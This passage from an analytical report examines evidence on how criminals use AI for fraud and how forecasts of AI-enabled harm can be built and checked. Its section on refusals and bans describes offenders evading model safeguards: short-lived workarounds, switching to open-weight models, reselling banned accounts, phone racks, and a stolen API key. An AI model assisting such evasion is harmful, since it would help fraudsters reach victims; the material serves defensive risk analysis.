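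The first three stages build knowledge and the last three put it to use. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI "saturates" the knowledge-building communities while the operational stages remain largely untouched, but their counts support a narrower claim. Even among the hackers, who account for most of the contrast, only about one in a hundred contributions mentioned AI. Without them, the rate is 0.14 per cent of posts and comments in the other two knowledge-building stages and 0.11 per cent in the three operational stages. The real gap is at the end of the chain, in the banking and laundering communities, where a rate of 0.14 per cent would have produced about 25 mentions and the researchers found eight.

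The search probably missed some AI use everywhere, because its list of terms did not include "AI" on its own. It would not have counted a forger who wrote "I got AI to do the photo", for example. Someone who has a chatbot polish a letter to a bank also has little reason to mention it.

The choice of communities matters more. Members of these nine discuss stolen cards, refunds, forged papers, bank accounts and laundering. None is devoted to the weeks of conversation that a romance scam requires, which is the work AI did best in the experiments. We can therefore learn about fraud against banks and shops from the Dread study, but little about scams that persuade victims to send money themselves.

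It also helps to explain why a technique might spread slowly. Someone active in several stages could carry an AI method from the hackers to the launderers. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 4,468 people, 8.8 per cent of the total, were active in three or more stages and wrote 48.4 per cent of the content. Part of this concentration follows from the definition, because someone who wrote only twice can't have taken part in three stages, and half of the other users wrote no more than twice.

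Communities for different operational stages have few members in common. Only 259 people took part in both the banking and the laundering communities, compared with the roughly 892 expected if members had chosen their communities at random. A launderer may therefore not hear about a method that hackers have used for a year.

### What AI companies and defenders see

AI companies can read what offenders type, even those who never post on a forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely originating in Cambodia, that OpenAI found after a lead from WhatsApp. The network's members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to victims, and make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it for office work, such as translating between staff and keeping records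 of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines.

This is good evidence of routine use inside an organised operation, but the evidence of harm is weaker. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. If 500 people had each lost $5,000, the total of $2.5 million would be about 0.01 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

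Hundreds of targets is also a small number for a scam compound. If each front-line worker in the Myanmar division handled two dozen chats, together they would be talking to about 6,000 people at once. Either the Cambodian network was small or OpenAI saw only part of its work.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI for scripts, impersonation, translation and replies to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators used both an automated chatbot and ChatGPT prompts typed by hand. OpenAI calls this combination unusual, which suggests that a person still handled each exchange in most of the romance scams it had found.

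Companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to choose striking ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company has found. They include a network of fake dating apps and an online shop for stolen payment cards. The report looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of offenders' work, but the company does not observe how the same offenders would work without AI.

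Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which seems to contradict the forum study. Both may be right about the people they studied. Anthropic based this claim on selected cases of hackers who were among the most successful users of its models, whereas Hughes and colleagues read the complaints of people who had failed. A few capable individuals may now do the work of a team while most beginners get nowhere. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse is consistent with this. It found that how well offenders coordinated an operation, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk from low-risk offenders.

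Between March 2024 and January 2025, a team of mostly Google researchers held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, including one workshop on scams. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report that participants in every field thought AI had lowered the barrier to entry. One scams specialist said that people were scamming more because it had become easier and cheaper. Another expected people who had never committed fraud to try it.

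Defenders can readily see that attacks have increased, but they can't easily tell who is behind them. A hundred extra messages from one established gang look much like a hundred from ten newcomers, so the specialists have better evidence for a rise in attempts per offender (*A*) than for a rise in the number of offenders (*N*). The forums are a better source on newcomers, because many of them go there to ask for help. Kelley and colleagues also caution that they heard from only one group of experts in each field, and that the experts gave their views at a particular moment while the technology was changing fast.

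Technical traces can cover much longer periods than interviews. One study cited by Hughes and colleagues found that reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams increased after the release of ChatGPT. Like a rise in losses, such an increase has many possible causes. Counts limited to AI services can also mislead. In a hypothetical case, criminals put up 1,000 phishing pages in each of two years, but the number made with AI app builders, which generate a website from a description, rises from 50 to 200. A security company that monitored only the app builders would report a fourfold rise, although the total number of phishing pages had not changed.

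AI may also make traces of fraud harder to recognise. Filters often find fraud by looking for wording and page designs that criminals reuse, but a language model can vary both each time. If filters detect fewer phishing pages, there may therefore be less phishing, or criminals may be disguising it better.

### Do public forums miss organised groups?

Two sources conflict on how much fraudsters use AI. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues questioned about AI from late 2024 onward used ChatGPT every day. Hughes and colleagues found that, in the same period, forum members discussing AI in commercial fraud mostly speculated and passed on news reports. They studied forums that anyone can join, and they suspect that only more professional operations use AI in corporate and consumer fraud. Those operations matter most for losses because, according to the FBI, they run most cryptocurrency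 investment fraud.

Hughes and colleagues answer that a real transformation elsewhere would have spread to the forums by now through tools or guides. That seems right for a new kind of malicious software, which someone could sell. It is less convincing for a trafficked worker who pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT and asks for a reply in Portuguese, because he has invented nothing to sell. An entire industry could adopt AI this way without any of it appearing in CrimeBB.

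The forum studies are therefore good evidence that AI had created few new hackers by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence that it had created few new scammers by then, because scammers need less technical help and may never visit a hacking forum. They are almost no evidence of how much faster the large scam companies now work.

### Substitution and delay

Most of the uses in these sources replace something offenders already had. Chatbots took over from code snippets, stock photographs, hired translators and copied scripts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Its example is a Cambodian scam network that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites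 and social media accounts.

A threat report may not show how much a gang gains by substituting AI for its earlier methods. A gang that already had tested English scripts and a gang that had no Japanese speaker would both appear as "used AI for messages", so the analyst has to find out what each gang used before.

Estimates of how long criminals take to start using a new capability differ widely. On Dread, the banking community first mentioned AI 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the laundering community first mentioned it after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these figures as a preliminary estimate of how much warning defenders could get by watching the hackers.

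These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. If the banking community's three mentions had fallen at random over the 38 months of data after the release, the first would have come at least as late as it did about one time in seven. Chance is much less likely to explain the launderers' delay if their five mentions were independent, but they may have come from one conversation. Someone could also have used AI for a year without writing about it, so a first mention doesn't show when use began.

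The forum study suggests a much shorter delay. Hughes and colleagues saw members adopt Claude for programming from January 2026, about when legitimate programmers did, which makes sense because both groups buy the same products. The delay was more than three years if measured from ChatGPT's release, but probably a few months at most if measured from when models became good enough for the job.

The two measurements may also describe different kinds of adoption. Offenders can use a general tool as soon as it works, since its maker has already done the difficult work. A use specific to crime, such as moving stolen money through accounts without alerting a bank, requires someone to adapt and test the tool, so delays of a year or more are plausible. A forecaster who applied the longer delay to translation or customer chat would expect a warning period that has already passed.

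### Responses to refusals and bans

When a model refuses a request, an offender can try to trick it, switch to another model or do without AI. Hughes and colleagues report that from late 2024 forum members struggled to find ways around the safeguards of mainstream models, and that the methods they did find usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model, though these models were slower and generally much weaker. A specialist in online harassment told Kelley and colleagues about a similar move from commercial chatbots to open models after companies added safeguards.

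The value of a refusal therefore depends on the next-best model. In the lost-phone example, the fraudster persuaded 100 parents with a chatbot and 80 without one. If the chatbot refuses and he persuades 90 with an open-weight model, the refusal has prevented ten of the 20 extra cases. If open-weight models improve until he can persuade 98, the same refusal prevents only two. (The figures for the open-weight models are invented too.)

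Hughes and colleagues still regard safeguards as one of the clearest successes in their data. Much low-level fraud earns little per victim, so having to find a new way around safeguards every few days can make it unprofitable at scale, even if a determined person can always find one. They suggest tracking what criminals charge for services that depend on evading safeguards, such as making fake nude images, which one seller offered for a dollar each in 2023. These services should stay expensive if safeguards are working.

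Offenders also switch models for reasons unrelated to refusals. OpenAI has banned groups that used several models for different parts of an operation, and in one case a Russian influence campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. If a scam company translates with one model and makes pictures with another, each developer sees only a harmless-looking part of the work. The lead from WhatsApp in the Cambodian case shows why companies need to share information, since the messaging platform can see what the model's developer can't.

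Bans have led forum members to resell accounts on the main chatbots and ask for help getting round the bans. From early 2026 they also talked more about racks of mobile phones and borrowed home internet connections, which make many automated accounts look like separate people. Some sellers of cheap access to Claude were cheating other offenders. Anthropic described hackers who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, so their misuse appeared under the company's name. These workarounds take money or time, but a count of banned accounts doesn't show how much, because one person may have held 20 of them.

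Scam operations can also switch to a different type of fraud. The Cambodian network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and OpenAI reports that its investigators routinely see groups move between types. A campaign that makes people wary of fake investments may push the same staff into impersonating the police, and an analyst who tracks only investment scams would record the campaign as a success.

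Enforcement against the forums can make offenders harder to observe. After police seized RaidForums, a market for stolen data, in 2022, a successor called BreachForums quickly took its place. Hughes and colleagues think that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube. Remaining members complain about falling traffic and chatbot-written posts meant to build someone's reputation. Researchers who use forum data to track AI adoption should compare the number of AI threads with the number of active human members. Otherwise, they may mistake a drop in active members for a loss of interest in AI.

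## Turning the evidence into a forecast and checking earlier forecasts

No study measures the number of offenders, their attempts, their success rate and the loss per success for the same group of fraudsters, so forecasters have to combine results from different studies and fill the gaps with guesses. The four-factor model lets readers see each guess and how much the forecast depends on it.

### A worked forecast

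Suppose that over two years AI increases the number of offenders (*N*) by 10 per cent, the attempts each of them makes (*A*) by 50 per cent and the chance of success (*P*) by 20 per cent, while the loss per success (*L*) stays the same. These inputs are illustrative, but the evidence gives some support for their relative sizes. The crime forums show few newcomers, which favours a small rise in *N*. The time savings in the phishing trial and the daily use of ChatGPT in scam compounds favour a larger rise in *A*. Experimental results for *P* range from no gain over an expert's email to a large gain over professional canvassers. The case for a change in *L* is weak, because the mix of crimes mostly explains why AI-labelled losses are larger.

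$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = 1.10 \times 1.50 \times 1.20 \times 1.00 = 1.98$$

Harm roughly doubles. Attempts contribute most, about 59 per cent of the increase if the analyst takes logarithms of the factors to turn their product into a sum.

Now suppose that mules and launderers are already busy and can handle at most 30 per cent more payments than today. Let *n*, *a*, *p* and *l* be the new value of each factor divided by its old value, and let *c* be the most that cash-out can grow:

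$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = \min(n \times a \times p,\; c) \times l = \min(1.98,\; 1.30) \times 1.00 = 1.30$$

Harm rises by 30 per cent instead of 98 per cent, and offenders have to give up about a third of the victims they could have persuaded. With the cap in place, better estimates of *N*, *A* or *P* would hardly change the forecast. If attempts tripled, harm would still rise by 30 per cent.

The cap does not always limit loss per success, *L*. If it applies to the number of payments, offenders do better by choosing richer victims, and a 20 per cent rise in *L* lifts the result from 1.3 to 1.56. If it applies to the amount of money launderers can move, richer victims do not help and the result stays at 1.3.

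The cap also changes how uncertain the forecast is. The low value for *P* in this table allows for victims growing warier as scams multiply.

| Ratio of new to old | Low guess | Central guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per offender | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Harm without a cap | 0.88 | 1.98 | 5.85 |
| Harm with cash-out capped at 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

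Without a cap, the forecast ranges from a small fall to almost a sixfold rise, but the cap lowers the highest value to 1.3. Finding out whether cash-out capacity is already fully used, for example by checking what launderers charge, would therefore improve this forecast more than another persuasion experiment. The uncapped forecast may be more accurate for romance-baiting, where labour is more likely to be the limit.

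### SaferAI's six steps

The lowest and highest results in the table are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, accounts for this by simulation. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI designed a six-step method for several kinds of AI risk and used it to build models of nine kinds of cyberattack, which they published in December 2025.

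1. They choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives about 560 possibilities, and they keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. One is invoice fraud by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, who uses phishing to get into a small company's email and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice.
2. They divide each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
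3. They estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from past cases, official statistics and industry data, and ask a specialist to review the result.
4. They choose a measurable sign of AI capability, in practice a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks.
5. They ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system could do the harder tasks in the benchmark.
6. They combine the answers in a simulation.

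Murray and colleagues tested whether the specialist's review in step 3 catches errors by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch gross mistakes, although it was a single test of one person.

Step 5 is unusual because it links benchmarks to crime. The researchers used Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They picked about five tasks of rising difficulty. For each one, they asked experts what the value of a factor would be if this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably do and criminals had full access to that system. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed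 their answers and revised them.

For the chance of success, these answers multiply along the chain of steps:

$$P = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is success at step *i*, and *B* is the hardest benchmark task the AI system can do. Small gains at many steps compound. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 6 per cent of the time. An AI system that raises each chance to 60 per cent roughly doubles the total, to 13 per cent.

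The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that person's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from one person avoids mixing an optimist's answers with a pessimist's. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses instead of one number.

### What the cyber models found

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, and rose most in the invoice fraud scenario. They attributed this to AI's existing ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets, which is consistent with the phishing trial.

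For eight of the nine scenarios, including invoice fraud, the estimates and the reasons for them came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert looked through its answers for implausible values. Expert elicitation is slow, so the researchers used it only for the remaining scenario, ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed each made 50 estimates and then revisited them.

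The researchers compared the language model's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Human experts might therefore have estimated a much larger uplift in invoice fraud. However, nobody knows the true value, and the experts may have been too pessimistic. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to be adjusting.

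In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce losses. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. Where the baseline included a small chance of very large losses, a narrower range lowers the average even if AI makes no difference, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the narrower ranges.

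Another result conflicts with the fraud studies, in which saved labour is among the best-supported effects. Across the nine scenarios, attempts per offender were never the largest source of change, because the language model predicted that offenders would run short of infrastructure or attract the police. This prediction may reflect a real limit that a phishing trial can't detect, or it may be wrong. Records of how many targets each offender contacts before and after adopting AI would help to show which.

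Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Where such models can go wrong

For fraud, the benchmarks are the weakest part of the forecast. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive anyone, and Murray and colleagues list the lack of a social-engineering benchmark among their limitations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only about 20 per cent of Cybench, yet a system built mainly on it won more trust over a week of chatting than university staff did. A forecaster who judged its usefulness for romance scams by its Cybench score would have badly underestimated it. Forecasters can also overestimate the risk, since a system may get much better at finding software flaws without becoming more persuasive.

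Even a relevant benchmark measures what a system can do rather than how offenders use it. The SaferAI models assume that every offender in a scenario uses AI fully and that no safeguard stops them, and they leave out any response by defenders. In the worked example, total harm rises by 98 per cent with full adoption, but by 39 per cent if offenders responsible for 40 per cent of the original harm adopt AI and the rest carry on as before.

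The factors also influence one another. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success should attract more offenders, but their models do not measure this link. If better odds in the worked example drew in 40 per cent more offenders instead of 10 per cent, harm without a cap would rise 2.5 times. If the extra attempts made people so wary that success rose by only 5 per cent, it would rise 1.7 times. Widening the range on every factor can't correct for both effects, because they push total harm in opposite directions and one may outweigh the other.

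### A Bayesian network for phishing

A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and each variable has a probability for every value it can take. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) sketch a richer one for phishing in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Some of its variables describe attackers, such as how well AI writes, and others describe defenders, such as email filtering. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

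A smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is an even chance that a given phishing email comes from an offender using a strong language model. With the model, the email is convincing 80 per cent of the time, and without it 30 per cent. The filter lets through one email in ten. An employee opens 40 per cent of the convincing emails that arrive and 10 per cent of the others. The chance that an email is convincing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55 per cent, so the chance that an employee opens it is

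$$0.1 \times (0.55 \times 0.4 + 0.45 \times 0.1) = 0.0265$$

If every offender used the model, this would rise from 2.65 to 3.4 per cent. The same network also gives the probability that a language model helped to write a malicious email. That probability rises from 50 to 64 per cent once an employee has opened the email, because employees open AI-written emails more often.

A network can also combine opinion with data. Suppose an expert believes that employees open 20 per cent of a certain kind of email, and the analyst gives that opinion the weight of 50 observed emails. In a test, employees then open 20 out of 200. The combined estimate is (10 + 20) out of 250, or 12 per cent. The expert's opinion has less influence as more data arrive.

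To forecast fraud, an analyst would have to extend the network beyond the opened email to include whether the victim pays, whether the bank stops the payment and whether the offender cashes out. She could also add a variable for public wariness, which lowers both the chance that each attempt succeeds and the number of offenders who find fraud worthwhile. But each new arrow needs more probabilities, and the forecast will still be a guess if those probabilities are guesses. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities, and they warn that industry reports, a common source for baselines, may overstate threats such as phishing to stimulate demand.

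One proposed check is whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. Nobody has run that test on a fraud network, but older forecasts made without a formal model can now be compared with events.

### Automated spear phishing, forecast in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, made forecasts for about the next five years. At the time, attackers had to choose between sending crude messages to many people and tailored messages to a few. The report predicted that AI would ease this trade-off and expand labour-intensive attacks such as spear phishing, unless defenders adapted.

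The evidence for the change in capability is good. In the 2024 phishing trial, automated emails drew as many clicks as an expert's and took almost no human time. The forecast was somewhat early, because its five-year window ended in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

Other forecasters were too cautious. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2022 model of AI's effect on cyberattacks in which AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30 per cent, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. In the trial two years later, AI and human experts both achieved a click rate of 54 per cent. The trial was small, but it suggests that the 2022 model's optimistic case was the likely one.

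It is much harder to check whether spear phishing has expanded as a result. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That comparison begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release and does not separate tailored attacks from bulk ones. The 2018 report was right about the mechanism and slightly early on the date, but its prediction that spear phishing would expand remains unconfirmed.

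### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The table estimates losses for the years between by assuming constant growth of 34 per cent a year, and compares these estimates with the losses the FBI recorded.

| Year | Path to Deloitte's figure | Losses reported to the FBI |
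|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $29.8 billion | |
| 2027 | $40.0 billion | |

Total losses were almost exactly on the forecast path in 2024 and 6 per cent below it in 2025. To reach $40 billion, they would have to grow by 38 per cent a year for two more years. If they keep growing at the 2025 rate of 26 per cent, they will reach about $33 billion in that time.

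A forecast should also do better than a simple rule. Extending the 21 per cent growth of 2023 would have given $18.3 billion for 2025, and extending the average growth since 2020 would have given nearly $26 billion. Deloitte's projection came closer than either, so it has some merit as a forecast of total fraud.

Deloitte's $40 billion projection is nearly impossible to test as a forecast about AI. Its starting figure is close to the total losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2023, most of which had nothing to do with generative AI, so losses could reach $40 billion even if AI contributed nothing. If the projection is read as a forecast of AI fraud alone, it is far above both the $893 million of AI-labelled losses in 2025 and the highest estimate of the losses AI added that year, $4.8 billion. To make its claim about AI testable, Deloitte would have had to forecast total losses both with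 and without AI.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's ratings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gave a probability rather than a dollar figure. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which it published in January 2024, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95 per cent. The report also rated how much AI would help different attackers, from highly capable states to organised criminals to opportunists with few skills. It expected AI to help all of them with social engineering, which includes phishing, and to help the least skilled the most, though from a low base.

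The forecast's two-year period ended in January 2026. One possible check is the government's yearly survey of British businesses. The share that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months fell from 50 per cent in the 2024 edition to 43 per cent in the 2025 edition. This counts against a large rise in the number of attacks, but it doesn't refute the forecast. The survey counts affected businesses rather than attacks, better phishing emails are harder to notice, and AI may have kept the share from falling further.

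The evidence for the Centre's ratings varies by group. Organised criminals did take up AI for social engineering, as the daily use of ChatGPT in scam compounds shows, although nobody has measured how many more victims they reached. For the least skilled, the forum study found almost no uplift in hacking. The Centre's most striking rating, that these people would gain most in social engineering, is also the least tested, because the forum study offers little evidence on it and no published trial has tested novice fraudsters.

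The words "from low base" matter when estimating harm from the ratings. If AI takes an amateur from one victim a year to three, his uplift is 200 per cent, or two extra victims. A gang that goes from 1,000 victims to 1,100 has an uplift of only 10 per cent, but it adds 100 victims, as many as 50 such amateurs. Jackson and colleagues criticise AI companies for defining dangerous capabilities with vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The Centre's scale has the same weakness, so two analysts could agree on every rating and still expect very different losses.

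The Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) predicted that a few capable states would make the most advanced use of AI and that most other actors would rely on commercial and open-source models. The second prediction has held up well among the criminals in the forum study, who turned to Claude when it became good enough. The Centre also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Six months after the report, as Jackson and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People still directed the campaign, so it was not fully automated, but the Centre's judgement was beginning to look too cautious.

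### BCG's doubling of successful scams

In a bolder forecast from 2026, the consultancy BCG estimates that once AI agents can run scams from start to finish without human help, the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90 per cent or more, and the number of successful scams could at least double. BCG accepts that current models can't quite do this, but it expects models able to run scams lasting a day or a week within one to two years, and open-weight models to catch up with the leading ones six to 12 months later. The forecast therefore can't be proved wrong before late 2027.

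BCG gives no method for either number. It also has an interest in the subject because it advises banks, and it uses the forecast to introduce five actions it recommends to them. The numbers may still be right, but readers have to rely on BCG's word.

The two numbers can at least be compared with each other. Economists measure how strongly volume responds to cost with an elasticity, written here as ε:

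$$\frac{\text{new volume}}{\text{old volume}} = \left(\frac{\text{new cost}}{\text{old cost}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

If cost falls to a tenth and volume doubles, the elasticity ε is about 0.3, so a 10 per cent cut in cost would bring only 3 per cent more successful scams. With an elasticity of 1, a fall in cost to a tenth would bring ten times as many. A doubling is therefore a modest response to a 90 per cent fall in cost, despite the alarming language.

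It would also make fraud much more profitable, since offenders would have twice as many successes while spending a fifth of what they spend now. BCG expects thousands of new scammers to join, and they would have good reason to keep joining until something else stopped them, such as wary victims, bank controls or expensive laundering. If offenders instead kept their total spending the same and made ten times as many attempts, successes would only double if the chance of success fell to a fifth of its current level. BCG mentions banks' detection systems but doesn't explain what would limit the increase to a doubling, and its "or more" allows almost any larger number.

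The 90 per cent fall in cost may not apply to the whole operation. For the gang that spends 60 per cent of its budget on conversation, making conversation ten times cheaper cut total costs by only 54 per cent. With a 54 per cent fall, a doubling implies an elasticity of about 0.9, three times the earlier figure. The same headline is therefore consistent with offenders who hardly respond to cost and with offenders who respond almost in proportion. Compounds that rely on cheap trafficked labour would probably save even less.

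BCG could make the forecast testable by naming a country, a type of scam, a survey with fixed questions and a year. The $442 billion in worldwide losses it quotes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance would be a poor baseline because the Alliance has since changed its questionnaire.

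## Deciding which findings carry over to other kinds of misuse

Even with a good baseline, a forecast of fraud losses covers only fraud. To apply findings about fraud to cyberattacks or engineered diseases, an analyst has to work out which conditions produced each finding and check whether those conditions also hold for the other kind of misuse.

### Six features to compare

The table compares fraud with two other harms on the six features that matter most, using rough judgements. In one, someone uses a language model to write thousands of letters to politicians that seem to come from their constituents. In the other, someone releases a disease to kill thousands of people.

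| Feature | Fraud | Faked letters from voters | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people want to do it? | Very many | Some campaigners and governments | Very few |
| Can offenders practise and learn from failure? | Yes, every day | Yes | Rarely, and at great risk |
| Does success need physical materials? | Hardly any | No | Yes |
| Can one success be catastrophic? | No | Unlikely | Yes |
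| Must offenders collect money afterwards? | Yes | No | No |
| Do defenders see enough attempts to learn? | Yes | Only if they recognise the letters | No |

Each finding depends on only some of these features, so counting the matching rows would be misleading. The finding that cash-out limits theft with stolen passwords depends on the thief's need to collect money. A bank's power to freeze accounts would not stop the letter writer, who wants to change a vote, or the biological attacker, who wants to kill people.

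The finding that AI-written text works about as well as a skilled person's depends mainly on the task, so it should carry over to letters to legislators. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an experiment that suggests it does. Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the AI-written ones only a few per cent less often.

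How much an easier method adds to a crime depends partly on how many of the people willing to commit it already know how. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a region are willing to commit fraud and 900 of them know how. A tool that teaches the rest raises the number of capable offenders by 11 per cent. Suppose also that ten people there would like to cause mass deaths and one of them knows how. A tool that teaches the other nine raises that number tenfold. If AI has created few new fraudsters, one reason may be that most people who wanted to commit fraud could already do it, and this reason would not apply to mass killing.

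Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks the ability to release a plague and the wish to do so rarely occur in the same person, because people with the skill usually have careers and a lot to lose. He fears AI will give the ability to people who already have the wish. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few skilled people want to carry out an attack, but it shows little about how many unskilled people do.

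Practice matters because it limits the harm bad advice does to the person following it. A fraudster whose script fails loses a few minutes and can try another one the same afternoon. He can also copy what works for others, as most of the cybercriminals studied by Hughes and colleagues do. Someone attempting a biological attack may injure himself, use up his materials or attract the police the first time he makes a mistake. An AI system that is wrong a third of the time would therefore help him less than it helps the fraudster. But advice may also be more useful to someone who can't learn by trial and error. Amodei worries about a model that guides an unskilled person through a complex process over weeks or months, as technical support might. Uplift measured in fraud could therefore overestimate or underestimate uplift in biology.

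A chatbot can do less of the work in a crime that requires physical materials. If the crime needs a laboratory, the written part may be a small share of the total work. The skill needed to handle the materials is a separate barrier, but Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security.

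Defenders against fraud can learn from about a million complaints a year to the FBI alone. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has stopped people from using such weapons. An analyst can compare fraud losses before and after police shut down a laundering service, but can't make that kind of comparison for a crime with almost no cases.

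### Why a method carries over and a number does not

The 26 per cent rise in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 reflects conditions particular to American fraud as well as an unknown contribution from AI. The figure does not apply even to fraud in Australia, and there is no reason to expect attacks on power stations to increase at the same rate.

Asking what would have happened without AI carries over to any crime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same comparison to misuse on the scale of a whole civilisation:

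$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

The paper treats what a person can do with help as a function *f* of what they can do alone (*C*<sub>user</sub>), what the AI system can do (*C*<sub>AI</sub>), and the outside access available to them (*X*), for instance to tools or information. It does not specify *f* or assume that help always improves the result. Any claim that AI has amplified a person's ability, whether a fraudster's or a chemist's, needs an explicit baseline.

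Looking for a limiting step also works outside fraud. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the stages of a cyberattack that require the most time, effort and knowledge, and uses more than 12,000 real attempts to misuse AI to see which stages attackers used it for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists what evaluators should establish about any dangerous capability, including what the offender can already do, which bottleneck the model weakens, which physical constraints remain, and whether the capability also helps defenders.

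The formula for added fraud losses, *S* × *u* × *c*, can be applied to other kinds of misuse but may not give a useful answer, because it starts from the losses in cases that mention AI. If there are no known cases of AI-enabled biological attacks, *S* is zero and so is the result, whatever the values of *u* and *c*, even if the risk is large. The four-factor model is more useful here because an analyst can enter a chance of success for an attack that has never happened, although she will have to guess it.

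Conclusions about defence need the same check as numbers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Anderljung and Hazell that defenders against phishing should rely mainly on measures such as email filters, not on restricting the model. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this conclusion to cyberattacks and to biological weapons, where they recommend controls on buying the necessary materials.

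The argument is weaker when extended to biology. Phishing defences improved over decades against a constant flow of attacks, whereas defenders against biological weapons have had few attacks to learn from. Requests for help with a weapon may also be easier to recognise than requests for a persuasive email. Amodei reports that Anthropic runs a classifier that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, and that it has generally been robust. He also supports screening orders for synthetic DNA, but to complement safeguards on models, not replace them.

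### Updating a belief with evidence from fraud

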